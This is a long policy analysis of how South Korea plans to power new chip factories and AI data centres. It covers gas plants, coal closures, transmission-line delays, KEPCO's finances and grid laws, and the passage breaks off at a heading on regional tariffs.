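Making the panels, turbines and nuclear fuel for 1 GW also causes emissions, but probably less than half a million tonnes a year. Greenpeace and Solutions for Our Climate gave a similar figure for gas in a 2025 report. They estimated that 3 GW of gas plants at Yongin would emit at least 9.77 million tonnes a year, or about 3.3 million per gigawatt.

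A chip factory with its own gas plant would thus emit only about an eighth more than one that ran on the average grid mix. That average also understates the emissions a new factory would cause on the grid. The country's reactors and solar panels don't produce any more when a factory switches on, so coal and gas plants with spare capacity have to supply the extra power. If each fuel supplied half of it, the factory would cause 5.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, well above the figure for gas alone. So until South Korea closes its coal plants or adds carbon-free plants to supply new factories, connecting a factory to the grid isn't cleaner than building it a gas plant.

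### Heat without a gas plant

An electric boiler turns one unit of electricity into almost one unit of heat. A heat pump delivers more because it moves heat instead of making it. Chip factories produce a lot of lukewarm cooling water, and a heat pump that draws on this water to supply heat at 70 or 80 °C can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Making steam this way is harder, and two units is more realistic.

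A gas boiler emits about 0.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. On the average grid mix of 2025, an electric boiler would emit about 0.36 tonnes, and a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity would emit about 0.12. Heat pumps would therefore already cut emissions, but electric boilers would raise them unless they ran on clean power that nobody else needed.

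Within South Korea, surplus solar power is most likely to be available in Honam, where solar farms can produce more electricity at midday than the region uses. An electric boiler with a hot-water tank or a steam store could run on that surplus, and a gas boiler could provide heat during cold, dark weeks. A combined heat and power plant would add to the surplus because it would keep generating electricity at noon while supplying the factory with steam.

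Kim's condition, that the process needs heat, is too easy to meet because every chip factory needs some. The decision should depend on how much heat the Honam factories need as steam and how much they need as warm water, which heat pumps could supply.

### The power supply at four sites

The largest of the four best-known projects is almost 200 times the size of the smallest, and only Yongin has firm plans for its own gas plants.

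| Site | Expected size | Opening | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongin chip cluster | 15 GW | Samsung's first factory in 2029 | Gas plants on site, plus grid lines |
| Honam chip complex | 6.3 GW | First factories from 2029 | Grid lines, and possibly a gas plant for heat |
| Ulsan data centre | About 0.1 GW, perhaps growing to 1 GW | Second half of 2027 | Unclear, probably gas at least in part |
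| Haenam AI computing centre | 0.04 GW, later 0.08 GW | 2028 | Grid; direct renewable supply is an aim |

#### Yongin

The government chose gas for Yongin because the chip cluster needs power sooner than KEPCO can build long-distance lines to it. Planners expected to build gas plants there within two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Declared RE100... The Power Supply Dilemma of Yongin Semiconductor Cluster*. Under the plan described in the same newspaper's *Six LNG Power Plants in Yongin Semiconductor Complex*, six plants burning liquefied natural gas (LNG) would supply 3 GW between 2030 and 2036, and lines from elsewhere would bring in more than 7 GW from 2037.

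The plan still includes the gas plants. *KEPCO, SamsungElectronics, and SK Hanik Form 'One Team' Partnership* (Kim, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government, KEPCO and the two chipmakers agreed to supply Samsung's part of the cluster from three LNG plants and a transmission line from the east coast. The three plants are probably the earlier six, counted by site with two units at each. *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료* (황, 2026) reports that Samsung's factories are expected to need 9 GW and SK hynix's 6 GW. Gas plants supplying 3 GW would therefore cover a third of Samsung's demand.

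In October Samsung published a plan to pipe heat from power generation at Yongin to flats, hospitals and schools as well, according to 서울신문. This would make the plants more efficient in winter, though homes need little heat in summer. It would also make the plants harder to close, because a whole district could depend on them for heating by 2037. The original plan was to use gas temporarily, until the power lines arrived.

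SK hynix's part of the cluster is a useful precedent for Honam. The energy company SK E&S wanted to build a combined heat and power plant at the SK hynix site. In April 2024 a senior official at the trade ministry, then responsible for energy, said the site would have enough electricity and heat without it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK E&S LNG Power Plant Not Allowed*. Sharma reports in *South Korea approves 1.05GW gas power plant for Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* that the ministry later approved the 1.05 GW plant anyway, with the state-owned Korea Midland Power as a partner. The partners had said it would replace ageing thermal plants rather than add to the country's total. If the old plants burned coal, emissions per megawatt-hour would fall by about half, but the new plant could run for 30 years.

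#### Two proposals for cleaner gas

At the parliamentary audit on 22 October, the lawmaker Heo Seong-mu said that the Yongin gas plants ran against carbon neutrality and called for "e-methane" as an alternative, according to 최 (2026), in *용인반도체 LNG발전 탄소중립 역행…허성무 "e메탄 대안"*. Producers make e-methane by splitting water with clean electricity and combining the hydrogen with captured carbon dioxide. It works in an ordinary gas plant, but every step loses energy. If splitting water is 70% efficient, making the methane 80% and the power station 55%, less than a third of the original electricity comes back:

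0.70 × 0.80 × 0.55 ≈ 0.31

The emissions that Greenpeace and Solutions for Our Climate expect from the 3 GW of plants imply that they would generate about 24 TWh a year. Running them entirely on e-methane would take almost 80 TWh of clean electricity a year, more than half of what 100 GW of renewables would produce. E-methane makes more sense as a stored fuel for a few weeks of low renewable output than as a chip factory's everyday fuel.

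The other proposal is to mix hydrogen into the gas, which the two organisations call ineffective. Hydrogen contains less than a third as much energy as the same volume of natural gas. A fuel accurately labelled "50% hydrogen" by volume therefore gets only about 23% of its energy from hydrogen, and cuts carbon dioxide emissions by about the same percentage even if the hydrogen is clean.

#### Honam

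In June Kim promised 6.3 GW for the Honam factories and presented them as a way to use the region's power locally rather than send all of it to the capital (이, 2026, *기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급"*). An August agreement provides for about 3 GW from 2029 and more than 6 GW later, all delivered through power lines and substations. A gas plant would add to that supply.

A new gas plant would also no longer be quick to build. Park Ju-heon, an energy economist at Dongduk Women's University, told a forum in July that a gas turbine ordered now would arrive only after 2030, iNews24 reported. The first Honam factories are supposed to need power in 2029. Unless the government can divert turbines from another project, the factories will have to open without a new gas plant, and they could perhaps keep using whatever heat source they start with.

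Park also called for easier licence extensions for old reactors. At the same forum, Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the university KAIST, estimated that the chip and AI projects would use 348 TWh a year (박 2026, *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급"*). This estimate is too high because it assumes that all 39.7 GW run at full power all year.

#### Ulsan

SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services are building a data centre in the southeastern port of Ulsan that is due to open in the second half of 2027. SK wants to expand it to 1 GW. Chey Tae-won, SK's chairman, said in September that talks with global technology companies about the additional 900 MW were nearly finished (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). The 900 MW still depended on a deal, which leaves about 100 MW for the centre now under construction.

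SK's gas company owns a large gas-fired power station in Ulsan, so gas is the most likely source of at least part of the supply. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 75% would use 6.6 TWh a year, and generating that electricity from gas would emit about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

#### Haenam

The national AI computing centre in Haenam, on the southwestern coast, has the strongest claim to a location with clean energy and is by far the smallest of the four. A company owned by the government and a group led by Samsung SDS broke ground on 3 August. According to *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공* (한, 2026), the centre will start with 40 MW and grow to 80 MW. It is due to open in 2028 with 15,000 AI chips. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, praised the site's plentiful renewable energy.

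On 28 October, Haenam county, the climate ministry and the regional government signed an agreement to remove obstacles to renewable energy. *해남군, 'RE100 산업생태계 규제혁신' 맞손… 솔라시도 AI데이터센터 탄력* (한, 2026) reports that the county hopes to supply data centres directly from large solar farms. The agreement covers permits and planning but does not include any electricity sales.

The largest solar farm under construction in the county already has a customer. Work on the 400 MW project began four days after the computing centre's ceremony, and its owners will sell the output to SK hynix from 2028, according to 서울신문's *해남 혈도간척지서 국내 최대 400MW급 태양광발전사업 착공* (2026). By coincidence, the farm would produce almost exactly what the finished computing centre would use in a year:

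Solar farm: 0.4 × 8.76 × 0.15 ≈ 0.53 TWh

Computing centre: 0.08 × 8.76 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53 TWh

SK hynix and the computing centre could not both truthfully claim this electricity. The country's largest solar farm would also cover little more than 1% of the needs of SK hynix's Yongin factories, which would use about 42 TWh a year at a load factor of 80%.

### Would the 12th plan add gas?

Kim's remarks on gas changed during 2026. In January he said that cutting the power sector's emissions meant reducing both coal and LNG generation, according to World Nuclear News. On 18 August, two weeks after the briefing on the plan, he said that gas power would "inevitably" increase somewhat. On 11 September he told the Electronic Times that South Korea would not meet the new demand by expanding coal and gas.

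Environmental groups took the August remark as a reversal. Shin Min-joo of Greenpeace said it overturned both the national emissions target and the 11th Basic Plan. S&P Global reported that under the 11th plan, gas's share of electricity would fall from 28.2% in 2024 to 25.1% in 2030 and 10.6% in 2038.

The remarks are compatible if Kim meant more gas plants that each run less. 노 (2026), in *AI 전력수요 메울 LNG 70GW⋯전력 판매수익·용량요금, 사업성 가른다*, describes this combination, with gas capacity of 70 GW, including plants that would switch to hydrogen, and falling output from LNG. The 10.6% in the 11th plan is about 75 TWh. If 70 GW of plants produced it, their capacity factor would be:

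75 ÷ (70 × 8.76) ≈ 12%

Owners of a gas plant that runs for about a thousand hours a year at full power still have to pay staff and repay loans for the other 7,700 hours, so they need "capacity payments", which pay them for keeping the plant available. Without these, they would have good reason to press for more running hours. The plants at Yongin would run far more, at about 93% of capacity, if their emissions match what Greenpeace and Solutions for Our Climate expect.

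In PLANiT's study, gas output depends heavily on whether plants' running hours are limited. PLANiT first modelled a scenario in which coal plants close, gas plants run at no more than 15% of capacity, and gas produces 44 TWh a year. It then lifted the limit and added demand from the mega-projects. Gas output rose to 208 TWh with 20 GW of extra demand and to 224 TWh with 30 GW. Emissions in the 30 GW case were 1.6 times the 56 million tonnes that, according to the study, the national target allows the power sector.

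Greenpeace blames the mega-projects for this, but the comparison both adds demand and lifts the limit. The last 10 GW of demand added only 16 TWh of gas generation. If the first 20 GW added gas generation at a similar rate, lifting the limit accounts for about 130 of the additional 180 TWh. Gas generation in the model may not rise so evenly with demand, but Greenpeace's explanation fits the results less well than the argument by PLANiT's Kim Ja-hyun that more renewables won't reliably cut emissions unless the government also restricts how much gas plants run.

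The September promise to quantify the reduction in coal and gas in the 12th plan is useful only if the figures are in terawatt-hours. A target in gigawatts would measure capacity, which is a poor guide to emissions because they depend on how much the plants run.

### Closing coal plants and keeping ten in reserve

South Korea has promised to stop generating electricity from coal by 2040. On 18 September the ministry and the committee drafting the 12th plan proposed closing all 60 operating coal units in stages, according to *정부, 2040년까지 석탄발전 단계적 폐지…10기는 비상전원 유지* (김, 2026). Most will presumably have reached the end of their design lives by 2040. The other 21 would close early, between 2037 and 2039.

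Up to ten of those 21 coal units might stop normal operation but stay ready to restart in an emergency as "security power" (이, 2026, *2040년 석탄발전 21기 조기폐지 추진…최대 10기 '안보전원' 검토*). A bill to support coal workers and the regions that lose their plants would also allow this. Solutions for Our Climate objects that adding large power stations while keeping old coal units would reverse the energy transition, and that batteries and demand management should be used instead.

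A reserve can emit little carbon dioxide if it rarely runs. Suppose the ten units have a combined capacity of 8 GW. They would emit about 0.7 million tonnes a year if they ran for 100 hours, but 30 million tonnes if they ran half the time, which is more than half of the power sector's limit in PLANiT's study. Emissions therefore depend much more on the rule for starting the units than on the number of units. The rule could, for example, require a declared shortage and cap the hours per year. The government could also forbid owners to sell the power in the ordinary market, so that a high price alone would never be a reason to run.

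For a country that imports its fuel, coal has the advantage as a reserve that it can be stored beside a power station for months, while LNG slowly evaporates in its tanks. But an idle coal unit can take a day or longer to start, which is too slow for a sudden breakdown or a cloudy evening. It suits a long shortage that planners can foresee, such as an interruption of gas imports.

Critics have reason to fear that reserve coal plants could return to normal service. Germany let its reserve coal plants back into the market in 2022, after Russia reduced gas deliveries. In South Korea, a smaller disruption could be enough. 이 (2026) points out in *석탄 단계적 퇴출, 재생E는 확대…'2040 전환' 관건은 전력망 시간차* that the government wants to replace coal with LNG, pumped storage and renewables, but that the renewables depend on transmission lines that may come late. If a data centre opened before its transmission line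 was ready, someone would be likely to propose restarting a coal plant.

### When "powered by clean energy" would be true

Under yearly matching, the claim is fairly easy to justify for one site. The owners of the computing centre in Haenam could make it truthfully if they bought 0.53 TWh a year from a second solar farm like the one that supplies SK hynix. The farm should be new, because buying from an existing one only takes clean power from other customers. No other customer should count the same electricity.

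Yearly matching is much harder for all the AI and chip projects together. Even if developers built every planned renewable plant and reactor by 2040, and the old reactors kept running, the additional output would be about 10 TWh a year too small to both replace coal and supply the projects. A claim of yearly matching would therefore fail narrowly, even before counting the extra demand from electric cars and heat pumps.

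Hourly matching would require enough clean power to be available to each site at all times, including at night and in bad weather. The computing centre would need about 60 MW in every hour. Besides a second solar farm and batteries, it would need contracts with wind farms or reactors for cloudy weeks. Under present plans, Yongin would fail in nearly every hour because its factories would be relying on the gas plants.

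The government could also cheat at the hourly standard by assigning the output of South Korea's existing reactors to data centres and chip factories on paper. Those reactors produce about 21 GW on average, day and night, so the government could declare most of these sites clean in almost every hour. Emissions wouldn't fall, because homes and older factories would get a dirtier share of the same electricity. An honest hourly claim therefore has to rest on plants that would not have existed without the new demand.

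Both standards count only electricity, so they leave out steam. A chip factory in Honam could match every kilowatt-hour with new solar and wind power and still burn gas all year for heat. The claim would hold only if the company also reported the fuel burned for its steam, including any that another company burned on its behalf.

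## Building transmission lines before demand arrives

Yongin will get gas plants because KEPCO can't build long-distance lines there in time, and delays in building lines threaten much of the rest of the August plan too. Most solar and wind farms are in Honam and on the southern island of Jeju, while Yongin and most existing data centres are near Seoul. According to *에너지고속도로와 전력망대전환* (PwC Korea, 2026), the Seoul region bought 40.6% of the electricity sold in South Korea in 2025. The city of Seoul generates only about 7% of the electricity it uses.

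Honam's renewable capacity should grow from 21.3 GW in 2026 to 46.1 GW in 2030 if KEPCO builds its planned lines, Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Renewable Energy from Honam* reports. The existing lines from Honam to the Seoul region can carry only 4.5 GW. On a clear spring day, renewable plants with a capacity of 46.1 GW might produce about 35 GW. Suppose Honam's present users take 7.5 GW, the new chip complex takes its full 6.3 GW and the lines to Seoul are full:

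35 − 7.5 − 6.3 − 4.5 ≈ 17 GW

Somebody would have to store those 17 GW, send them over new lines or switch the plants off.

South Korea's grid has long lagged behind its power stations. PwC Korea found that the transmission network grew by only 26% while peak demand doubled from 47 to 94 GW and generating capacity grew by 154%.

### Stranded power plants and rejected data centres

Nuclear and coal plants on the east coast already have a combined capacity of about 18 GW, but the lines out of the region can carry only 11 GW. Reactors get priority on these lines, so the privately owned coal plants have run at 20 to 30% of capacity on average. A new line would therefore bring Seoul more coal power at first, as well as nuclear power, unless the government limits how much the coal plants run.

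In Honam, the shortage of lines mainly affects solar developers. The government listed 205 substations as full, 164 of them in the Honam area, and restricted new connections to them until 2031, according to Asia Business Daily's *Donghaean-Metropolitan Transmission Line "Terminus"*. This effectively stopped new solar permits there. Developers can still get flexible connections if they accept curtailment. A Korean court has treated curtailment measures as private-law measures rather than administrative orders (Shin & Kim's *Korean Court Recognises Private Law Nature of Curtailment Measures* (2026)), so an owner who objects probably has to bring a civil claim.

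Near Seoul, the shortage affects electricity users. Large new users must pass a grid impact assessment, which checks whether the local network can supply them. PwC Korea lists 24 applications in Incheon, the port city west of Seoul, from June 2024 to September 2025, all of which failed. Nineteen were for data centres, with a combined demand of 950 MW.

KEPCO can free some capacity without building anything. The ministry's February work plan would give priority to the projects the grid needs most, instead of first come, first served. KEPCO's revised grid rules, described in Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating "Delayed and Bogus Power Generation Projects"*, also let a committee cancel the grid contract of a power plant that makes no progress. These measures help where developers are holding capacity they don't use, but they can't free enough to carry another 17 GW out of Honam.

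### Finding the power first and the site second

Until now, the government or a company usually chose a site and KEPCO then had to connect it. At the August forum, the Korea Energy Economics Institute expected this order to reverse, with planners finding places with spare power first and then putting industry there, 류 reported. Regional electricity prices are supposed to push companies toward those places. A new law on AI data centres also eases grid impact assessments for sites outside the Seoul area, according to Shin & Kim.

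The Honam chip complex is the first big test of this approach. The ministry and KEPCO want to start supplying it by June 2030 from existing 345-kilovolt lines nearby at Sinjangseong and Singwangju, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Phase 1 Power Supply to Honam Semiconductor Cluster*. This requires much less new line than supplying a similar complex near Seoul. But the Sinjangseong substation is 77 months late because of a site change and permit problems, so moving a factory closer to the power doesn't remove local obstacles.

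The complex runs day and night, so a yearly electricity surplus in Honam isn't enough either. On a January night, the complex would depend on wind farms, the region's reactors, batteries and power from elsewhere.

Yongin is an exception to the new rule because it lies in the region with the least spare grid capacity. The companies have already invested there, and chip engineers and suppliers are nearby. Those are good reasons to keep the site, but keeping it means the largest new user still follows the old method.

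### The west-coast energy highway

The government's "energy highway" is a set of high-capacity lines that would carry power from Honam up the west coast to the Seoul region. The lines would use high-voltage direct current (HVDC), which flows in one direction, while the current in the ordinary grid reverses many times a second. HVDC needs expensive converter stations at both ends, but it loses less power over long distances, works well in undersea cables and lets operators control how much power flows.

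PwC Korea gives these dates, based mainly on the transmission plan that accompanies the 11th Basic Plan.

| Line | Length | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| Saemangeum to Seohwaseong | 220 km | December 2031 |
| Sinhaenam to Dangjin | 290 km | December 2036 |
| Saemangeum to Yeongheung | 210 km | December 2038 |
| Sinhaenam to Seoincheon | 350 km | December 2038 |

The government now wants to finish the first line in 2030. The four lines total 1,070 km, although PwC Korea and the government describe the highway as a 620 km route. The shorter figure may come from an earlier design, or it may include shared stretches only once.

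The plan is to build the highway in modules of 2 GW. If each line has one module, the highway would have a capacity of 8 GW and raise the total transmission capacity from Honam to the north to 12.5 GW. Only 2 GW of the new capacity is due around the time Honam's renewable capacity is supposed to reach 46.1 GW. On the spring day in the example, the first line would reduce the surplus from 17 to 15 GW.

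Storage would make the lines more useful. A line that carries only solar power is nearly empty for most of the day, but batteries in Honam could fill it after sunset. *기후부 25.2조 확정…반도체 전력·용수 확충, 전기차 43만대 지원* (이, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget, which the National Assembly passed on 2 December, includes 572.4 billion won for batteries on the transmission grid. At an assumed 200,000 won per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 2.9 GWh of storage, which could fill a 2 GW line for less than an hour and a half each evening.

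The technology is a further risk to the 2030 date. KEPCO chose Hyosung Heavy Industries to develop the valves that convert the current and the equipment that controls them. Hyosung has built a 200 MW system of this type and is still developing one ten times as large, according to *우태희의 효성, HVDC 핵심설비 선점…LS는 ‘원팀’ 맞불* (홍, 2026). Four Korean companies are developing the transformers, and the decisive tests are due around 2027. The first line will also serve as the trial of the new equipment, so a fault found in the trial could delay the line.

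Buying proven equipment abroad would carry less risk of delay, though a few foreign companies dominate that market and have long backlogs. The government wants a Korean industry that can export, much as it does with solar panels. LS Electric, which competes with Hyosung, has hedged by agreeing to a joint venture with the American company GE Vernova.

The usual estimate for the west-coast lines is about 11 trillion won. That is 1.4 trillion won per gigawatt, roughly what a gigawatt of solar panels costs. The estimate probably doesn't include everything needed to use the power at the northern end. One line would end in Incheon, where PwC Korea's map shows many substations with no spare capacity in 2031. Without stronger local lines, power from Honam could reach Incheon but not a data centre a few kilometres away.

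After the west coast, the government wants to add the south and east coasts and complete a U-shaped network in the 2040s.

### Why lines open late

류 reported from the August forum that 30 of the 54 transmission and substation projects in the 11th Basic Plan were expected to be late. KEPCO, counting only major lines, found a higher share delayed, 26 of 31, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee, Start by Visiting the Hanam Substation*. Major lines cross more towns and need more permits.

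PwC Korea lists some of the longest delays.

| Project | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong | 150 months | Late choice of route, refused permits |
| Dangjin power station to Sinsongsan | 90 months | Late choice of route, uncooperative permit offices |
| Sinjangseong substation | 77 months | Change of location, uncooperative permit offices |
| East coast to the Seoul region | 66 months | Late choice of route, refused permits |
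| Sinsiheung to Sinsongdo | 66 months | Late substation work, demands for another route |

A transmission line crosses many municipalities, and each can hold up the whole project by refusing a permit. None of the delays in the table comes mainly from a lack of engineers or cable. In the last case, Siheung refused to let KEPCO dig up its roads, and work resumed only after a lawsuit and talks about a detour. Mayors who refuse usually have their voters' support, because residents would have to live near towers that carry power to other people.

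The National Assembly tried to speed up the building of transmission lines with a special act on the national grid, which took effect in September 2025. A committee under the prime minister handles disputes and has designated 99 priority projects, Transformers Magazine reported. For these projects, the government can shorten or skip the work of the local siting committee and use special rules for environmental reviews. In return, it offers more compensation and gives local governments 60 days instead of 30 to comment, according to Asia Business Daily.

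The aim is to cut the time needed to complete a line from 13 years to 9. A line that enters the process in 2027 would then open in 2036 instead of 2040, which is still too late for SK's 2035 target for its data centres. Opposition has also grown since the act took effect, with new opposition committees in Jeolla, Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, according to Asia Business Daily's *Power Grid Siting Committee Suspended for One Month*. Lawsuits may cancel out any months the shortcuts save in the official procedure.

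### Paying for lines with a company in debt

KEPCO has to pay for most of this while owing about 200 trillion won. It built up much of the debt when fuel prices rose sharply and the government kept electricity prices below cost. If two-thirds of the debt carries a 3% rate, KEPCO pays about 4 trillion won a year in interest, more than a third of the estimated cost of the whole energy highway.

The law also caps KEPCO's borrowing. The National Assembly raised the limit to up to six times KEPCO's capital and reserves, but only until 31 December 2027 (Asia Business Daily's *'Up to 6 Times More KEP Bonds Issued' Amendment to KEP Act*). Unless lawmakers extend the higher limit, it will expire just as grid work is due to accelerate.

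The 2027 budget gives KEPCO 500 billion won of new capital. With a borrowing limit of six times capital, the company can then borrow another 3 trillion won. That is still small compared with the total transmission programme to 2038, which officials have said will cost about 73 trillion won.

One proposal would let citizens invest in transmission lines through a fund. The fund would pay for construction, and KEPCO would pay it a regulated return, which would go to the investors. Supporters hope that people who profit from a line will object to it less. But the people with savings to invest are often not the farmers who live beside the towers, so the fund would reduce opposition only if it reserved good terms for local residents.

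A fund wouldn't make lines cheaper either. KEPCO can borrow at low rates because lenders expect the state to back its debt. If the fund's investors wanted a 5% return and KEPCO could issue bonds at 3.5%, raising 11 trillion won through the fund would cost an extra 165 billion won a year. The fund's main financial advantage would be to keep some borrowing off KEPCO's books, but customers would still pay for the lines through their bills.

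At the August forum, Park Tae-woong, chair of the Green Paper Forum, suggested separating grid investment from KEPCO altogether. Solutions for Our Climate argues in *성공적인 에너지 전환의 핵심, 계통 거버넌스 개선 방향* that KEPCO has a conflict of interest, because it plans the grid and decides who may connect while owning thermal power plants that compete with renewables. In Britain and the United States, separate system operators plan the network and manage connections. A new owner or planner might treat renewables more fairly, but it would face the same opposition from mayors and residents.

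### The three grid laws

*앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…'3대 메가' 전력수요 대응* (김, 2026) reported that on 20 August the National Assembly opened transmission construction to private companies. Until then, only KEPCO could build transmission lines. The Assembly amended three laws to make this change. Reports mostly describe the amendments as a package, so how the changes are divided between the second and third rows is partly inferred from what each law covers.

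| Law | Subject | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Special Act on the Power Grid | Faster procedures and compensation for national grid projects | Private companies can build these projects after review by the prime minister's committee |
| Electric Utility Act | Licences for the electricity business | Companies other than KEPCO can build transmission lines and hand them over |
| Electric Power Source Development Promotion Act | Permits and land for power plants and lines | A company that builds shared connections for offshore wind farms can get a developer status like KEPCO's, with powers to acquire land |

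The model is "build-transfer". A private company finances and builds a section of line, then transfers it to KEPCO, which pays for the finished work and owns and operates the line. In Asia Business Daily's *The Era of the Renewable Energy Spot Market Ends*, the ministry's second vice minister, Lee Ho-hyun, distinguishes this from a model in which companies also operate what they build and earn money from it. The ministry plans competitive bidding, penalties and a cap on profits.

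Lee's reply to the charge of "privatisation" is convincing about ownership. But build-transfer does little to ease KEPCO's debt, because KEPCO has to pay for the line when it takes over. The private company only carries the loans during construction, usually at a higher interest rate than KEPCO would pay.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much time it saves. Suppose a 2 GW line costs 2.5 trillion won and takes four years to build, with the company paying 6% interest and KEPCO 3.5%. The money is outstanding for two years on average, so private finance adds about 125 billion won. If the line then opens a year earlier, runs at 30% of capacity and replaces gas power that costs 100 won per kilowatt-hour, it saves:

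2 × 8.76 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 TWh, or about 530 billion won

On these assumptions, private construction pays for itself if it saves about three months. An official from the ministry's grid division similarly argued at a forum in July that individual projects might cost more but the country could gain if delays and spending on expensive power fell (Kim (2026), in *Power Grid Bottlenecks Cannot Be Solved by Private Sector Participation Alone*).

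It is doubtful whether private companies would save even three months. Cho Hwan-ik, a former president of KEPCO, told the forum that private companies were unlikely to win over residents any better than KEPCO. Jeong Jae-ryong of the builder GS Engineering & Construction agreed. His company had abandoned a 1-trillion-won data-centre project because of local complaints, and a private builder without the power to compel land sales can offer owners only money. Jeong wanted KEPCO to choose the route and acquire the land, leaving design and construction to companies.

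That division of labour leaves the slowest steps with KEPCO. Kim Jae-gun, who heads KEPCO's power grid division, made the best argument for the new laws, calling build-transfer a temporary way to share a heavy construction load in the early 2030s. If KEPCO gets permits for dozens of lines at once, it may well be short of staff and contractors. Private builders would then help, but only after the permits arrive.

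### Objections along the routes

The best-known conflict over a Korean power line took place in Miryang, in the southeast. Many elderly farmers there spent years resisting a 765-kilovolt line from nuclear plants on the coast, and police cleared their protest camps in 2014. Campaigners from Miryang and neighbouring Cheongdo still oppose large transmission projects. 정 reported that on 25 August they demanded the repeal of the three laws, calling them the worst of bad laws and saying they give companies privileges and sweeping powers at the expense of democracy.

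The campaigners also say that the government is forcing 3,800 km of high-voltage lines through 54 areas for the sake of the Yongin chip complex. That is close to the 3,855 km total for the 99 projects on the official priority list. But the list assigns only 85 km directly to industrial complexes and 3,679 km to connecting carbon-free power plants. These categories understate Yongin's role, because much of the carbon-free power would go to the Seoul region, where Yongin is the largest new user. Still, many of the lines would have a purpose without Yongin, since the government also wants to replace coal.

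Lee Jung-hyun, who helps lead a campaign against transmission towers in North Jeolla, rejects the idea that money can settle the dispute. At a meeting with Kim Sung-whan on 8 May, Lee said that the system forces other regions to make sacrifices so that companies that use a lot of electricity can gather in one place, and asked for a social dialogue body to change this. Kim replied that lines are sometimes unavoidable between regions with too much power and regions with too little, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Sungwhan* (2026).

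The government had already suspended the siting committees for a month and promised to make them more representative. At the May meeting it proposed "grid income", a yearly payment to residents near high-voltage lines on top of existing compensation. Local governments already receive 2 billion won for each kilometre of overhead line. PwC Korea reports that areas along two German lines receive at most 40,000 euros per kilometre, about a thirtieth as much. The German lines run underground, however, which suggests that residents may care more about having to see the lines than about the payment.

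On 5 August, a day after the presentation to the president, the ministry broadened its offer, proposing to build up to 40% fewer new towers, bury lines where many people live, choose routes more openly and share more of the benefits, according to 이 (2026), in *기후부, 전력망 갈등 해법 내놨다…송전철탑 최대 40% 감축·지중화 확대*. The ministry also wants to put large users in regions with plenty of power and store surplus solar power in Honam, so that the country needs fewer lines. It plans to finalize the proposals after hearing more opinions.

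Some of the reduction would come from towers that carry several circuits one above another. These need fewer sites but stand taller, so a village beside one may not feel better off. Replacing the wires on existing towers with higher-capacity ones seems more promising because it adds capacity without a new route. Burying a line removes the towers, but it costs several times as much and can still require digging up roads, which Siheung refused to allow.

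The August offer answers part of Lee Jung-hyun's objection by adopting the principle that industry should move towards the power, but it doesn't apply that principle to Yongin. At the July forum, Lee Dae-yeon of the Korea Energy Economics Institute suggested letting communities apply to host lines instead of having KEPCO impose a route. That could work for a substation, which can go in one of several towns, but it's harder for a line because one unwilling town in the middle can still block it.

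### Lines for demand that never comes

Many applications for power are speculative, and Kim Sung-whan doubts some of the data-centre forecasts, so KEPCO could build lines that nobody needs. Repaying the 2.5 trillion won cost of a 2 GW line over 40 years at 4% interest would take about 126 billion won a year. A finished 1 GW data centre that costs 65 trillion won and lasts ten years would waste 6.5 trillion won for each year it sat idle without electricity, about 50 times the yearly cost of the line.

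That is a strong argument for building some lines early, though a few may turn out to be unnecessary. However, KEPCO's customers pay for an unused line, whereas delays cost the data centre's owner money, and residents get the towers in either case.

Some lines are much riskier to build early than others. Of the 99 priority projects, 73 connect carbon-free power plants, and most of these would still be useful without AI if the government closes the coal plants. Even the lines from Honam to Seoul could carry power in reverse to the southern chip factories on winter nights. But a short line or substation that serves a single data-centre site has no other use if the company cancels.

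For those dedicated connections, KEPCO could require a large deposit or a contract that makes the developer pay for its capacity even if it goes unused. Speculators who only want to raise the price of a plot would probably drop out, but serious developers could afford these terms because the connection costs little compared with the AI chips.

The government needs a sound test of demand for the shared lines, and it is weakening the one it has. KEPCO's measures for the energy highway include exemption from preliminary feasibility studies, according to Asia Business Daily's *"No Future Without Power Grids"... KEPCO Accelerates Energy Highway Construction*. Lee Jong-soo of Seoul National University argued at the August forum that the state should judge grid investments by national competitiveness instead of economic return, a test that almost any line to a chip factory could pass. It would be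 safer to start permits for all four west-coast lines now, because permits take longest and cost relatively little, and to order cables and converters for each later line only once enough power plants or factories to use it are under construction.

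## Regional electricity prices, a data-centre tariff and a new regulator

KEPCO charges a chip factory in Yongin the same price for electricity as a steelworks beside a nuclear plant, even though supplying Yongin requires long new power lines. The August plan would lower industrial prices in regions with plenty of power, create a separate tariff for AI data centres and set up a dedicated electricity regulator. By the end of September the ministry had published a design for the regional prices but none for the data-centre tariff.

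### One price for the whole country

KEPCO charges different rates to homes, factories and "general" users such as offices. Large customers pay a basic charge for the capacity they reserve and an energy charge per kilowatt-hour, which varies by season and hour but not by location. Industrial customers paid an average of 181.9 won per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Data centres are classed as general users, whose rate reached 172.99 won at the end of 2025 after rising 35% in four years, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 전용요금제 '감감무소식'…1원 차이에 연 87억6000만원*.

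Take a 2 GW transmission line that costs 126 billion won a year to repay. If new factories near Seoul use three-quarters of its capacity on average, the line costs:

126 billion won ÷ (2 × 8.76 × 0.75 TWh) ≈ 10 won per kilowatt-hour

A line that carries only solar power and runs at 30% of capacity costs 24 won. But KEPCO spreads this cost across all its customers, which raises everyone's price by about 0.2 won. The company whose factory made the line necessary pays the same 0.2 won as everyone else, so it saves nothing by building closer to a power station.

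### The draft regional tariff

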